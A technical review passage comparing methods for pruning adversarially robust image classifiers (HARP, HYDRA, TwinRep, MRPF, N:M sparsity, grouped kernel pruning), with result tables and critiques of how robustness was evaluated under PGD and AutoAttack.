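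LAMP ranks each weight by its square divided by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large in magnitude. ERK gives a layer with $c_i$ input channels, $c_o$ filters and $k\times k$ windows a density proportional to $(c_i+c_o+2k)/(c_i c_o k^2)$, so small layers keep a larger share of their weights.

Zhao and Wressnegger also measured how much the budget matters compared with the choice of weights. They used HARP to prune VGG16 on CIFAR-10, learning only the layer-wise rates, only the importance scores, or both. At 99 percent sparsity, accuracy under PGD was 46.74 percent with learned rates alone, 39.80 percent with learned scores alone and 48.71 percent with both. At 99.9 percent sparsity, learned scores alone did better than learned rates alone, at 34.03 percent versus 28.02 percent, and learning both gave 37.36 percent.

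These experiments all removed individual weights, and neither ERK nor LAMP applies directly to filters. A filter budget also has to account for the link between neighbouring layers. For example, keeping all 64 filters in VGG16's first layer also keeps all 64 input channels of the second. The first layer does less than 1 percent of the network's multiplications on a CIFAR image, but the second does about 12 percent.

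### How HARP prunes channels

HARP's channel version learns one score for each input channel and one rate for each layer. Its objective adds a FLOPs penalty to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_{r,S}\ F_{\text{adv}}(\theta\odot M)+\gamma\,\max\!\left\{\frac{\mathrm{FLOPs}(\theta\odot M)}{a_t\,\mathrm{FLOPs}(\theta)}-1,\ 0\right\}$$

$F_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss under attack. $S$ contains the scores, $r$ contains one trainable number per layer, and together they determine the mask $M$. The target $a_t$ is the share of FLOPs that the pruned network may use. If the target is 25 percent and the network currently uses 40 percent, the penalty is $(0.40/0.25 - 1)\gamma = 0.6\gamma$. Once the network reaches the target, the penalty is zero, and pruning further does not lower it.

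A sigmoid function turns each layer's number $r^{(l)}$ into the share of channels that the layer keeps:

$$a^{(l)}=a_{\min}+(1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r^{(l)})$$

The floor $a_{\min}$, a tenth of the overall target, prevents HARP from removing any layer entirely. If a layer has 256 input channels and its share is 0.4, HARP keeps the 102 channels with the highest scores. Each score starts proportional to the sum of the absolute weights attached to its channel, so the search begins with channels ranked by weight magnitude.

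HARP applies the straight-through estimator to the rates as well as the scores. Each layer's rate receives the combined gradient of all the layer's mask entries. The robust loss raises the rate where extra channels would help, and the FLOPs penalty lowers it, more strongly in layers where each channel uses more FLOPs. The search starts with nearly the whole network and raises $\gamma$ in small steps until the network meets its target.

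In a residual network, the first convolution of a block and the convolution on its shortcut can read the same feature maps. If each learned its own rate, they would keep different numbers of channels. HARP therefore trains the rate of the layer inside the block and copies it to the shortcut layer so that the channel counts match. However, a feature map can be removed only if both layers drop it.

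Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP with Robust-ADMM and HYDRA on CIFAR-10, using VGG16 and ResNet18. They cut the networks' FLOPs by factors of 2 to 20 and tested them with ten-step PGD, but published the results as curves without exact values. HARP and Robust-ADMM performed similarly up to a factor of 4, but Robust-ADMM performed worse than HARP at 10 and 20. HYDRA lost a lot of accuracy even at a factor of 2.

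### HARP and HYDRA with and without S2AP

In 2025, Piras and colleagues reran the two score-based methods to test S2AP on channels. S2AP makes the mask less sensitive to small changes in the importance scores. At each step of the search, it moves the scores slightly in the direction that raises the robust loss, calculates the update there, and then undoes the move. During fine-tuning, it does the same with the remaining weights.

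The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues describe AutoAttack at 8/255 as their test throughout.

| Network | FLOPs cut by | HYDRA | HYDRA + S2AP | HARP | HARP + S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4× | 49.32 | 50.85 | 49.60 | 50.36 |
| ResNet18 | 15× | 38.69 | 39.79 | 48.28 | 48.63 |
| VGG16 | 4× | 47.02 | 47.33 | 47.37 | 48.18 |
| VGG16 | 15× | 33.15 | 34.53 | 37.38 | 37.17 |

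HYDRA and HARP both learn their scores against a robust loss, and the main difference is that HARP also learns a pruning rate for each layer. The learned rates make almost no difference at a compression factor of 4, but at a factor of 15 they add 9.6 points on ResNet18 and 4.2 on VGG16. This is the best available evidence that the layer-wise budget matters for channel pruning. It also fits the bottleneck explanation, since a uniform budget makes a layer too narrow only when compression is high.

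HYDRA's results at a factor of 4 contradict its earlier ones. A uniform cut of that size removes about half the channels, and HYDRA's original paper reported only 38.0 percent for a VGG16 with half its filters, nine points lower than the result here. The most likely reason is different training, so HYDRA's earlier collapse at moderate compression is probably weak evidence of how much filter pruning must reduce performance.

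S2AP changes robust accuracy by −0.2 to 1.5 points. The paper reports no error ranges for channel pruning, but many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs in its weight-pruning tests. Part of the gain may come from the modified fine-tuning, since the paper doesn't test the channel masks alone. In the paper's timings, S2AP lengthened the mask search for ResNet18 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

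In the same paper, channel pruning still loses accuracy compared with weight pruning, much more on VGG16 than on ResNet18. Cutting FLOPs by 15 times under a uniform budget would keep about 26 percent of the channels and 7 percent of the weights, so the closest comparisons are weight-pruned networks at 90 and 95 percent sparsity. HARP's weight-pruned ResNet18 scored 49.47 percent at 90 percent sparsity and 48.29 percent at 95 percent, so the channel-pruned version, at 48.28 percent, is barely behind. For VGG16, the weight-pruned networks scored 45.53 and 44.74 percent, and the channel-pruned network scored more than seven points lower.

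The absolute figures need some caution. At a factor of 4, HARP's channel-pruned VGG16 scores 2.3 points higher than the dense model's 45.09 percent, and higher than any weight-pruned VGG16 from unmodified HARP. In the 2024 benchmark, HARP scored only 40.01 percent with half of VGG16's filters removed. The differences between the table's columns are probably more reliable than the differences from the dense model's score.

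### TwinRep and the penalty hidden in its factors

In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues describe TwinRep, which writes each weight $w$ as a product $uv$ and trains both factors with the ordinary adversarial loss. It multiplies the factors together after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower.

The only explicit regularization is weight decay on the two factors. Its penalty for one weight satisfies

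$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)\ \ge\ \lambda|uv|=\lambda|w|$$

with equality when $u$ and $v$ have the same magnitude. The cheapest way to represent $w$ therefore costs $\lambda|w|$, while ordinary weight decay would cost $\lambda w^2/2$. TwinRep has in effect an ℓ1 penalty, the standard way to encourage sparsity. Ordinary decay pulls a weight of 0.01 towards zero with a force of 0.01$\lambda$, and the pull fades as the weight shrinks. The ℓ1 penalty pulls with the full force $\lambda$ all the way down.

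Li and colleagues describe the effect differently. Shrinking both factors by a small fraction $\lambda$ multiplies their product by $(1-\lambda)^2$, or roughly $1-2\lambda$, and they conclude that the scheme is equivalent to weight decay on the original weight. That is true of the decay step alone. But the loss reaches $u$ only through $v$, because $\partial L/\partial u=v\,\partial L/\partial w$. With equal factors, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the weight by about

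$$\Delta w\approx-2\eta\left(|w|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\lambda w\right)$$

The loss has little effect on a weight near zero, but weight decay still shrinks it by the same proportion at every step. A nonzero weight can keep its value only if the loss gradient with respect to it has magnitude exactly $\lambda$, which is the condition for an ℓ1 penalty. Li and colleagues make part of this point when they note that the factors' smaller gradients make weight decay more influential.

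The penalty acts on single weights, so its value is the same whether the small weights share a filter or are scattered across the layer. For filter pruning, Li and colleagues introduce a variant, Channel-Rep, which writes the layer's weight matrix as a product of two matrices, $W=AB$. The square matrix $A$ has one row and one column per filter, so each filter in $W$ is a mixture of the patterns in $B$. They argue that this mixing lets the filters that survive pruning carry information from all the others.

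The same kind of derivation supports them, if weight decay applies to both matrices:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right)\ \ge\ \lambda\sum_j\sigma_j(W)$$

Here $\sigma_j(W)$ are the singular values of $W$. A penalty on their sum favours a matrix whose filters are mixtures of a few patterns. Removing some filters from such a layer loses less information, because the remaining filters contain much of what was removed.

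Both variants train for 100 passes and prune once, after the 30th, removing the filters with the smallest Euclidean norms. The next table shows results for ResNet18, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. "Ordinary" means the same schedule without factors.

| Dataset | Training | Dense | 50% of filters removed | 70% of filters removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
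| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 81.5 / 51.1 | 78.0 / 47.4 | 69.7 / 37.1 | 78.0 / 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TwinRep | 81.2 / 50.0 | 77.8 / 48.1 | 74.5 / 45.9 | 78.8 / 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Channel-Rep | 81.6 / 50.1 | 79.1 / 48.6 | 77.4 / 47.7 | 79.8 / 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 52.0 / 27.2 | 50.1 / 24.9 | 37.3 / 18.5 | 48.8 / 25.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TwinRep | 51.8 / 27.0 | 51.0 / 25.2 | 38.3 / 20.6 | 51.3 / 26.7 |
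| CIFAR-100 | Channel-Rep | 51.3 / 26.7 | 50.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 23.5 | 49.3 / 25.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 45.6 / 21.4 | 42.4 / 19.7 | 25.1 / 12.0 | 42.5 / 19.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TwinRep | 45.5 / 21.3 | 44.3 / 20.1 | 27.2 / 13.1 | 44.5 / 20.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Channel-Rep | 45.0 / 20.9 | 44.6 / 20.4 | 35.2 / 15.6 | 43.4 / 19.9 |

The networks in the last two columns happen to be fairly close in size. If every layer loses 70 percent of its filters, about 9 percent of the weights remain useful in a plain stack of layers, and about 20 percent in a two-layer residual block. With ordinary training, the filter-pruned networks trail the weight-pruned ones by 11.1 points on CIFAR-10, 7.1 on CIFAR-100 and 7.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. With Channel-Rep for filters and TwinRep for weights, the gaps are 1.6, 3.2 and 5.2 points. The gap nearly closes on CIFAR-10, the easiest dataset, but shrinks much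 less on Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest.

These results also help explain why TwinRep did better with filters than with weights in the 2024 benchmark. For comparison, the benchmark quotes published accuracies of 49.30 percent for weights and 48.60 percent for filters, which match the TwinRep and Channel-Rep rows respectively. The benchmark's two versions of TwinRep therefore probably used different factorizations, each suited to its own pruning pattern. Li and colleagues also define their pruning ratio as a share of output channels. If the benchmark kept that definition, TwinRep's 90 percent refers to filters, and its filter-pruned networks are very small.

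### Pruning during robust training

In *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues learn the mask and the weights together, without needing a dense model to start from. Each input channel has a continuous mask value $m$, and the network keeps the channel if $0.5\tanh(m)+0.5$ rounds to one. Adversarial training updates both the weights and the mask values. Between the 20th and 240th of 300 epochs, a separate loss adds a penalty whenever the network exceeds its target number of operations. A pruned channel can return until the mask is frozen.

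To save time, the adversarial training uses a single gradient step from a random starting point. For comparison, Vemparala and colleagues trained dense networks the same way, pruned them using reinforcement learning to choose the rate for each layer, and then fine-tuned them for 30 passes. All the networks below use about 30 percent of the dense model's operations on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

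| Network | What goes | Pruned after training | Pruned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (dense: 81.52 / 40.65) | Weights | 79.08 / 40.35 | 78.43 / 38.59 |
| ResNet20 | Channels | 66.97 / 33.89 | 72.88 / 34.33 |
| ResNet56 (dense: 84.03 / 38.45) | Weights | 83.94 / 41.04 | 83.21 / 38.64 |
| ResNet56 | Channels | 74.75 / 36.95 | 83.40 / 36.89 |

Pruning during training instead of afterwards narrows the gap in robust accuracy between weight-pruned and channel-pruned networks from 6.5 to 4.3 points on ResNet20 and from 4.1 to 1.8 points on ResNet56. This is almost entirely because the weight-pruned networks become less robust. The channel-pruned networks are about as robust either way, but pruning during training raises their clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points. With half the operations left, the ResNet56 pruned during training had robust accuracy five points lower than the one pruned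 afterwards.

A comparison with Robust-ADMM shows the same pattern. At about 40,000 weights, the in-train method reached 70.73 percent clean accuracy and 39.31 percent under ten-step PGD, while Robust-ADMM reached 64.52 and 38.01 percent. At about 160,000 weights, the in-train method's clean accuracy was 6.3 points higher, and the two methods were equal under attack. They started from different architectures and used different adversarial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pruning during training.

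### Sensitivity-based rates and loss-based scores

MRPF, the method by Bai and colleagues, sets its layer-wise rates before pruning. If $s_l$ is the rise in adversarial loss when a small change to one layer's weights pushes the loss upwards, that layer's pruning rate is

$$p_l=\min\!\left(r_g\,\frac{1/s_l}{\sum_j 1/s_j},\ r_{\max}\right)$$

where $r_g$ is a global ratio and $r_{\max}$ is 80 percent. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for three layers. Their shares of the pruning are then 57, 29 and 14 percent. The printed formula can't be quite what the experiments used, because with $r_g$ = 0.5 it would remove only 29, 14 and 7 percent of the channels in these layers. An appendix describes a different normalization that brings the rates into the desired range.

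The clearest test of these sensitivity-based rates is on Tiny-ImageNet. With simplified adversarial fine-tuning and about three quarters of a ResNet50's FLOPs removed, they raised PGD accuracy by 4.0 points with one channel-selection rule and by 2.7 points with another. The MRPF networks kept about 9 percent more FLOPs, which may account for some of the gain. In the more heavily pruned pair, MRPF had the smaller network and was still ahead, by 1.5 and 0.7 points.

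Filter Robustness Estimation addresses a different choice, which filters to remove, by scoring each one according to its effect on the adversarial loss. Measuring that effect exactly would mean deleting every filter in turn and attacking the network again each time. A first-order Taylor expansion gives a cheaper estimate. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$, so one can score filter $j$ by

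$$I_j=\sum_{w\in\text{filter }j}\left|w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

When $L$ is the adversarial loss, a filter with large weights, which a magnitude ranking would keep, gets a low score if changing those weights would hardly affect the network's resistance to attack.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, Taylor scores brought little benefit. With about half of ResNet18's FLOPs removed on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.78 percent with magnitude scores, 48.76 with Taylor scores and 47.96 with LAMP scores. On VGG16, magnitude, the simplest rule, did best with 55.39 percent, compared with 53.35 for Taylor and 53.24 for LAMP. Because they define the Taylor score for a general loss such as cross-entropy, these experiments are an imperfect test of scoring by adversarial loss.

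### Fine-tuning compared with the choice of filters

Bai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters much more than the pruning criterion. With about three quarters of ResNet18's FLOPs removed, fine-tuning with the TRADES loss gave 51.95 percent robust accuracy, compared with 40.47 percent for MART and 30.45 percent for standard adversarial training. That is a range of 21.5 points, compared with 0.8 points between pruning criteria on the same architecture. The 0.8-point gap was measured at moderate compression, but five criteria, including random selection, also differ little in a plot for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 that extends to high compression.

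The study's starting point makes this result almost certain. Its dense ResNet18 has only 10.96 percent robust accuracy, so choosing filters well can preserve little robustness, and fine-tuning has to create nearly all of it. Pruning usually starts from an adversarially trained network, where removing the wrong filters can destroy robustness the network already has.

The range between losses in the MRPF study is also suspiciously wide. Zhao and Wressnegger trained dense ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with the same three losses and measured robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 49.48 percent for TRADES, 46.39 for MART and 45.30 for standard adversarial training. Since their results differ by only about four points, the weaker MRPF runs were probably poorly tuned or too short.

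Even so, other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Sehwag and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images left a filter-pruned VGG16 with no robustness, and PwoA, which fine-tunes without adversarial examples, is by far the weakest filter-pruning method in the 2024 benchmark. Adversarial fine-tuning is necessary, and with it, the layer-wise budget seems to matter more than the exact score at high compression.

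### Gains under AutoAttack

Some reported gains disappear under a correct evaluation. Madaan and colleagues (2020) reported 56.21 percent robust accuracy under PGD for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with ANP-VS, which prunes channels during adversarial training to suppress vulnerable features. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the ANP-VS code rescaled the images to have a mean of zero but still clipped the attacked images to between 0 and 1, which weakened the attack. They got 57.33 percent with that code, but robust accuracy fell to 31.10 percent when they scaled the images correctly.

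The 2024 benchmark has independent AutoAttack results for three of the other methods. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after filter pruning, with MRPF's own figures added.

| Network | Nominal share removed | Robust-ADMM | HARP | TwinRep | MRPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50% | 42.68 | 42.73 | 45.58 | 48.78 |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 40.79 | 42.09 | 45.21 | 50.86 |
| VGG16 | 50% | 39.67 | 40.01 | 43.13 | 55.39 |
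| VGG16 | 75% | 37.74 | 39.14 | 42.77 | 51.18 |

HARP still has an advantage over Robust-ADMM, which is negligible at 50 percent, more than a point at 75 percent and about four points at 90 percent, the same pattern as in Zhao and Wressnegger's PGD curves. TwinRep also still has an advantage, and at these two levels it is larger, about three to four points over HARP. Since TwinRep removes filters by a simple norm and has no learned budget, training a network to tolerate pruning appears to be at least as valuable as searching for the best mask. Nobody seems to have combined Channel-Rep with learned layer-wise rates.

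MRPF's lead over TwinRep is harder to accept. The percentages in MRPF's column are reductions in FLOPs, while the benchmark's may be reductions in filters. At the nominal 90 percent level, MRPF's ResNet18 has lost only 84 percent of its FLOPs. Keeping a tenth of the filters in every layer would remove around 95 percent, so MRPF's network could use about three times as many FLOPs as the benchmark's. The MRPF study also gives two results, 50.86 and 51.95 percent, for what appears to be the same TRADES-trained ResNet18, and its VGG16 scores are well above those reported elsewhere for robust dense VGG16s. MRPF's sensitivity-based pruning rates may well help, as the Tiny-ImageNet comparison suggests, but the size of the gain under AutoAttack needs an independent test.

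The in-train method has no AutoAttack results. Vemparala and colleagues added a Carlini–Wagner attack, but it relies on gradients, as PGD does, and can also fail when they are misleading. A stronger test matters more than usual here because training with single-step attacks can produce networks that resist weak attacks but fail against stronger ones. Such a test could undermine the claim that robustness stays level, but it wouldn't affect the gain in clean accuracy.

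## N:M sparsity and other patterns between weights and filters

Learned budgets and better training reduce the harm from filter pruning, but they don't eliminate it at high compression. Another option is to change the pruning pattern. N:M sparsity keeps at most N weights in every group of M, and Tasou and colleagues describe patterns like this as a practical middle ground between weight and filter pruning. An N:M network keeps all its filters, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can run the 2:4 version on their sparse tensor cores.

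No known study, including work from 2025 and 2026, has tested N:M sparsity on an adversarially trained convolutional network or vision transformer. It is therefore unknown whether 2:4 sparsity preserves robust accuracy. The available evidence comes from N:M networks with ordinary training and from a few other intermediate patterns.

### Training an N:M network

NVIDIA's recipe trains a dense network, removes the two smallest weights from every group of four, and then repeats the original training with the mask fixed. This preserves accuracy, but PyTorch's *accelerating neural network training* notes that it saves no training time because it requires two training runs.

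Zhou and colleagues train the sparse network in a single run. They keep a full set of dense weights throughout and repeat three operations at each step:

1. In every group of M weights, keep the N with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero in a temporary sparse copy.
2. Run the training images through the sparse copy and calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Apply that gradient to all the dense weights, including those that were zero in the copy.

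The third operation is the straight-through estimator, which HYDRA and HARP use for importance scores. It lets removed weights return. In the earlier example group of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, the sparse copy keeps 0.5 and −0.7. If the gradient raises the third weight by 0.01 per step while the others don't change, that weight reaches 0.51 after 21 steps and replaces the first weight in the sparse copy.

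The gradient for a removed weight is only a rough guide, because the loss was calculated with that weight at zero and the update applies to its stored value of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues found that these rough updates made the mask change more often than it would under ordinary dense training, and that accuracy suffered. Their remedy, SR-STE, adds a term that shrinks the removed weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\Big(g(\theta_t\odot m_t)+\lambda\,(1-m_t)\odot\theta_t\Big)$$

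Here $\theta_t$ is the dense weights at step $t$, $m_t$ is the current N:M mask, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the gradient at the sparse copy. The factor $1-m_t$ limits the shrinking to removed weights, so a removed weight returns only if the gradient keeps pushing it up.

On ImageNet, a 2:4 ResNet18 trained for 120 epochs reached 69.9 percent accuracy without the extra term and 71.2 percent with it. NVIDIA's recipe reached 70.7 percent after 200 epochs. When Zhou and colleagues made $\lambda$ slightly negative, so that removed weights grew, accuracy fell to 68.5 percent and the mask changed more than under any other setting.

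### Adding an attack to the loop

Adversarial training needs only one more operation, an attack on the sparse copy before the weight update. PGD holds the mask $m_t$ fixed and looks for a perturbation $\delta_i$ of each image that raises the loss of $\theta_t\odot m_t$. The gradient in the update then becomes

$$g(\theta_t\odot m_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(\theta_t\odot m_t,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

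and the rest of the SR-STE rule stays the same.

The attack has to target the sparse copy, not the dense weights behind it. In *Second Rethinking of Network Pruning in the Adversarial Setting*, an early version of the Robust-ADMM paper, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) pruned a digit classifier to a sixteenth of its width. It classified 87.8 percent of adversarial images correctly when they were generated against the pruned network itself, and 91.7 to 93.1 percent when they were generated against larger unpruned networks. Training on images made for the dense weights would probably leave the sparse network with a similar weakness to attacks that target it directly.

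Letting removed weights return does work under adversarial training when the mask is unstructured. FlyingBird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), restores some removed weights during training and produced the most robust weight-pruned networks at 90 percent sparsity in the 2024 benchmark.

The strength of the shrinking term, $\lambda$, would need retuning. Zhou and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.0002 in all their experiments. At a learning rate of 0.1, a removed weight that receives no gradient takes about 35,000 steps to halve. That is about seven passes through ImageNet with 256 images per step, but 89 passes through CIFAR-10 with 128 images per step, which is nearly as long as HARP's entire fine-tuning. Adversarial training may also make the mask less stable, because every change to the mask changes the network under attack and therefore the next training images.

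Sparse tensor cores would speed up only part of adversarial training. Ten-step PGD needs ten forward and ten backward passes for each weight update. The backward passes use the transposed weight matrix, where the groups of four run across filters instead of input channels. An ordinary 2:4 mask doesn't guarantee two zeros in each of these groups. Some newer methods choose masks that satisfy the 2:4 rule in both directions, which further restricts which weights can be kept.

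Another option is to freeze the robust weights and search only for the mask. HYDRA would only need to keep the two highest scores in each group of four instead of the highest scores in the whole layer. Danhofer's method instead learns a probability for each of a group's six possible masks, samples one mask per group during training and fixes the choice at the end. He used the ordinary loss, but the same procedure could use an adversarial loss.

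### Equal sparsity in every group

A fixed N:M ratio removes the same share of weights from every layer, every filter and every position in the 3 by 3 window, so a more important layer cannot keep a larger share of its weights.

Using the same N:M ratio in every layer rules out the learned layer-wise rates that Zhao and Wressnegger found helpful at high sparsity. A uniform N:M ratio should still do less harm than removing the same fraction of filters from every layer, because it doesn't create bottlenecks. At 1:16, each filter in VGG16's second layer keeps only 36 of its 576 weights, but the layer still produces all 64 feature maps.

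Zhou and colleagues suggest using different ratios in different layers, which would restore some freedom. On current NVIDIA hardware, though, each layer with 16-bit weights must be either 2:4 or dense, and every layer left dense reduces the speedup.

In *Spatial Re-parameterization for N:M Sparsity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how N:M sparsity restricts which window positions keep their weights. When 95 percent of a ResNet-50's weights are removed individually, the surviving weights in the early layers cluster in a cross shape around the centre of the window. N:M sparsity can't produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues imposed the same restriction on an unstructured method by making it keep the same share of weights at every position, and its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell less under a control rule that allowed the same number of masks but didn't tie them to positions, so the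 number of possible masks explains only part of the loss.

One remedy is to train a second set of weights, using only positions that unstructured pruning favours and the N:M mask already keeps. The two sets can then be added together after training without breaking the N:M pattern. This raised the clean accuracy of a 1:16 ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 1.2 percentage points.

N:M sparsity also has to remove some large weights. Suppose large and small weights are scattered at random through a layer. Unstructured pruning at 50 percent would keep every weight above the median. Some groups of four contain three or four such weights, but 2:4 sparsity can keep only two, so on average it removes 19 percent of the weights that unstructured pruning would keep. The next table gives this share for several patterns, along with the clean ImageNet accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured for ResNet-50. The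 dense network reached 77.3 percent.

| Pattern | Sparsity of pruned layers | Large weights lost to the quota (calculated) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:8 | 50% | 14% | 77.4% |
| 2:4 | 50% | 19% | 77.0% |
| 2:8 | 75% | 23% | 76.2% |
| 1:4 | 75% | 32% | 75.3% |
| 1:16 | 93.75% | 36% | 71.5% |

At equal sparsity, the pattern with larger groups loses fewer large weights and has higher accuracy. The calculated losses of large weights are only a guide, because real weights aren't randomly scattered and reordering the input channels before pruning can spread the large ones more evenly across groups.

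Zhou and colleagues report that their 1:16 network beats several unstructured methods at 95 percent sparsity, the best of which reached 70.6 percent accuracy. But the 1:16 network has 3.52 million weights, compared with 1.28 million for the unstructured one, so it is only about 86 percent sparse overall. Its total matches what one would get by leaving the final layer's two million weights dense and pruning everything else to 1:16. A comparison of robust accuracy could easily be misleading for the same reason.

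### Quotas within the window, tested with a single-step attack

The published robustness figures closest to N:M sparsity come from *Campfire* (Gamboa, Kudrolli and colleagues, 2020). Its "window" pruning limits the number of nonzero weights in each 3 by 3 kernel, for example to four of the nine. N:M sparsity sets the same kind of quota, but across input channels instead of within one kernel. The paper compares window pruning with pruning whole kernels and with a combination of the two.

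The model is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without adversarial examples and attacked with a single gradient step. Each figure is the percentage of test images classified correctly, and the reported perturbation limit is 0.05.

| Pattern | Clean, 60% sparsity | Attacked at 0.05, 60% sparsity | Attacked at 0.05, 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.29 | 41.71 | 41.71 |
| Quota in each window | 75.45 | 40.52 | 39.73 |
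| Whole kernels | 75.33 | 40.51 | 39.83 |
| Both combined | 75.38 | 40.42 | 40.03 |

(The dense network is the same in every column.)

The three patterns differ by at most 0.3 points under attack, and all of them lose one to two points compared with the dense network. Finer pruning has no visible advantage in robustness here and almost none in clean accuracy, so these sparsity levels may be too low to show a difference between the patterns.

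The attack used by Gamboa and colleagues was also weak. Later work on grouped kernel pruning tested a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy, which scored 28.7 percent under a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of only 0.01. Gamboa and colleagues' attack did less damage with a limit five times as large, when it should have done more. They may have applied their limit to rescaled images, which would make the real perturbation smaller.

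Danhofer proves a guarantee for 2:4 networks that could be mistaken for robustness. It concerns the effect of the mask on a prediction, not the effect of a changed image. He defines a prediction's confidence $\gamma$ as the smallest change in the output probabilities that would alter the predicted class. Masking one layer can't alter the prediction if

$$\gamma>L^d\,\|x\|\prod_i\|W_i\|$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $L$ limits how steep the activation function is, and $\|W_i\|$ is the operator norm of layer $i$.

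This condition is very hard to meet. The right-hand side also limits how much the output can change when a black image replaces $x$, so a network that satisfies the condition must assign the black image to the same class as $x$. Danhofer acknowledges that the bound is a worst case. His experiments are better evidence for 2:4 masks than the theorem is, but they measure clean accuracy.

### Column pruning in Robust-ADMM

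Robust-ADMM provides the only known comparison of weight pruning, filter pruning and an intermediate pattern, column pruning, within one adversarial training method. Column pruning removes whole columns of a layer's weight matrix. Removing half the columns from the earlier example layer leaves a dense matrix with 256 rows and 1,152 columns.

Robust-ADMM keeps the columns with the largest sums of squared weights. It applies the same pruning ratio to every layer.

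Ye and colleagues tested all three patterns on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and ResNet18, at four sizes from a half to a sixteenth of the original. They published the results as curves without exact values. Weight pruning had the highest clean and robust accuracy, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning. Ye and colleagues attribute this order to the restrictions each pattern imposes, and also suggest that weight pruning reduces overfitting.

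The comparison between weight and column pruning is more reliable, because keeping a sixteenth of the columns also keeps a sixteenth of the weights. Keeping a sixteenth of the filters keeps only about 1/256 of the weights, so column pruning's advantage over filter pruning may come largely from keeping more weights.

Column pruning, a moderate restriction on the mask, lowered robust accuracy somewhat at equal weight counts, but it is far more restrictive than 2:4 sparsity. With half the weights kept, column pruning keeps or removes 256 weights together, while 2:4 allows a separate choice within every group of four. If robust accuracy depends on the freedom to choose which weights to keep, 2:4 should come much closer to weight pruning than column pruning does.

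Column pruning could be fast because the smaller weight matrix is dense. But the software would have to compute the convolution as an explicit matrix product and skip the matching input rows, which standard convolution routines don't do. The layer also still needs each input feature map unless pruning removes all nine columns for that channel.

### Grouped kernel pruning and smooth kernels

Grouped kernel pruning divides a layer's filters into equal groups and chooses separately which input channels to remove from each group. This leaves dense blocks that ordinary hardware can run. Splitting the example layer into eight groups of 32 filters and removing half the input channels from each gives eight dense blocks of 32 × 128 × 3 × 3 weights. The blocks hold 294,912 weights in total, the same number as the 2:4 version, and the layer still produces all 256 feature maps.

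A grouped convolution runs such blocks in parallel. Each group needs its own inputs, so feature maps that several groups use may have to be copied, which would reduce the speedup.

Zhong, You and colleagues, in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, tried to make this kind of pruning improve robustness without adversarial training. They built on earlier work suggesting that convolutional networks rely too much on fine detail in images, which adversarial perturbations can imitate. On CIFAR-10 test images reduced to such detail at a medium setting, an unpruned ResNet-56 classified 50.8 percent correctly, while three structurally pruned versions classified 55.5 to 57.5 percent correctly. Pruning therefore appeared to increase the reliance on detail.

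Smoother kernels should respond less to fine detail. Zhong and colleagues' method, SR-GKP, scores each kernel $k$ by comparing every weight with its neighbours in the window:

$$\text{score}(k)=\sum_i\ \sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}\left|k_j^2-k_i^2\right|$$

A lower score means a smoother kernel. SR-GKP sorts the filters by score and assigns them to the groups in back-and-forth order, so that no group gets mostly rough filters. It then searches for the input channels for each group to keep, ranking the candidates partly by smoothness and partly by how much the kept kernels differ from one another. It doesn't rank by smoothness alone because removing the roughest kernels directly caused a large drop in clean accuracy.

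The score compares squared weights, so it ignores their signs. A weight of 0.5 next to one of −0.5 counts as perfectly smooth, although that pair responds strongly to a sudden change between neighbouring pixels. The score also falls when all the weights in a kernel shrink, even if their proportions stay the same.

The table shows results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with about 43 percent of the operations removed. Each method's results come from its saved network with the best accuracy under PGD.

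| Method | What goes | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Three-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | no | 93.24 | 42.58 |
| Magnitude (L1Norm-B) | filters | no | 91.94 | 43.71 |
| FPGM | filters | no | 93.37 | 44.66 |
| TMI-GKP | grouped kernels | no | 93.66 | 44.51 |
| SR-GKP | grouped kernels | no | 93.83 | 44.85 |
| Robust-ADMM | filters | yes | 78.37 | 61.15 |

SR-GKP beats the best filter-pruning method by 0.2 points and TMI-GKP, which prunes grouped kernels without the smoothness score, by 0.3 points. Zhong and colleagues chose the best saved network separately for each attack, which favours methods that produce many usable networks during fine-tuning. Differences this small could easily come from that selection or from chance.

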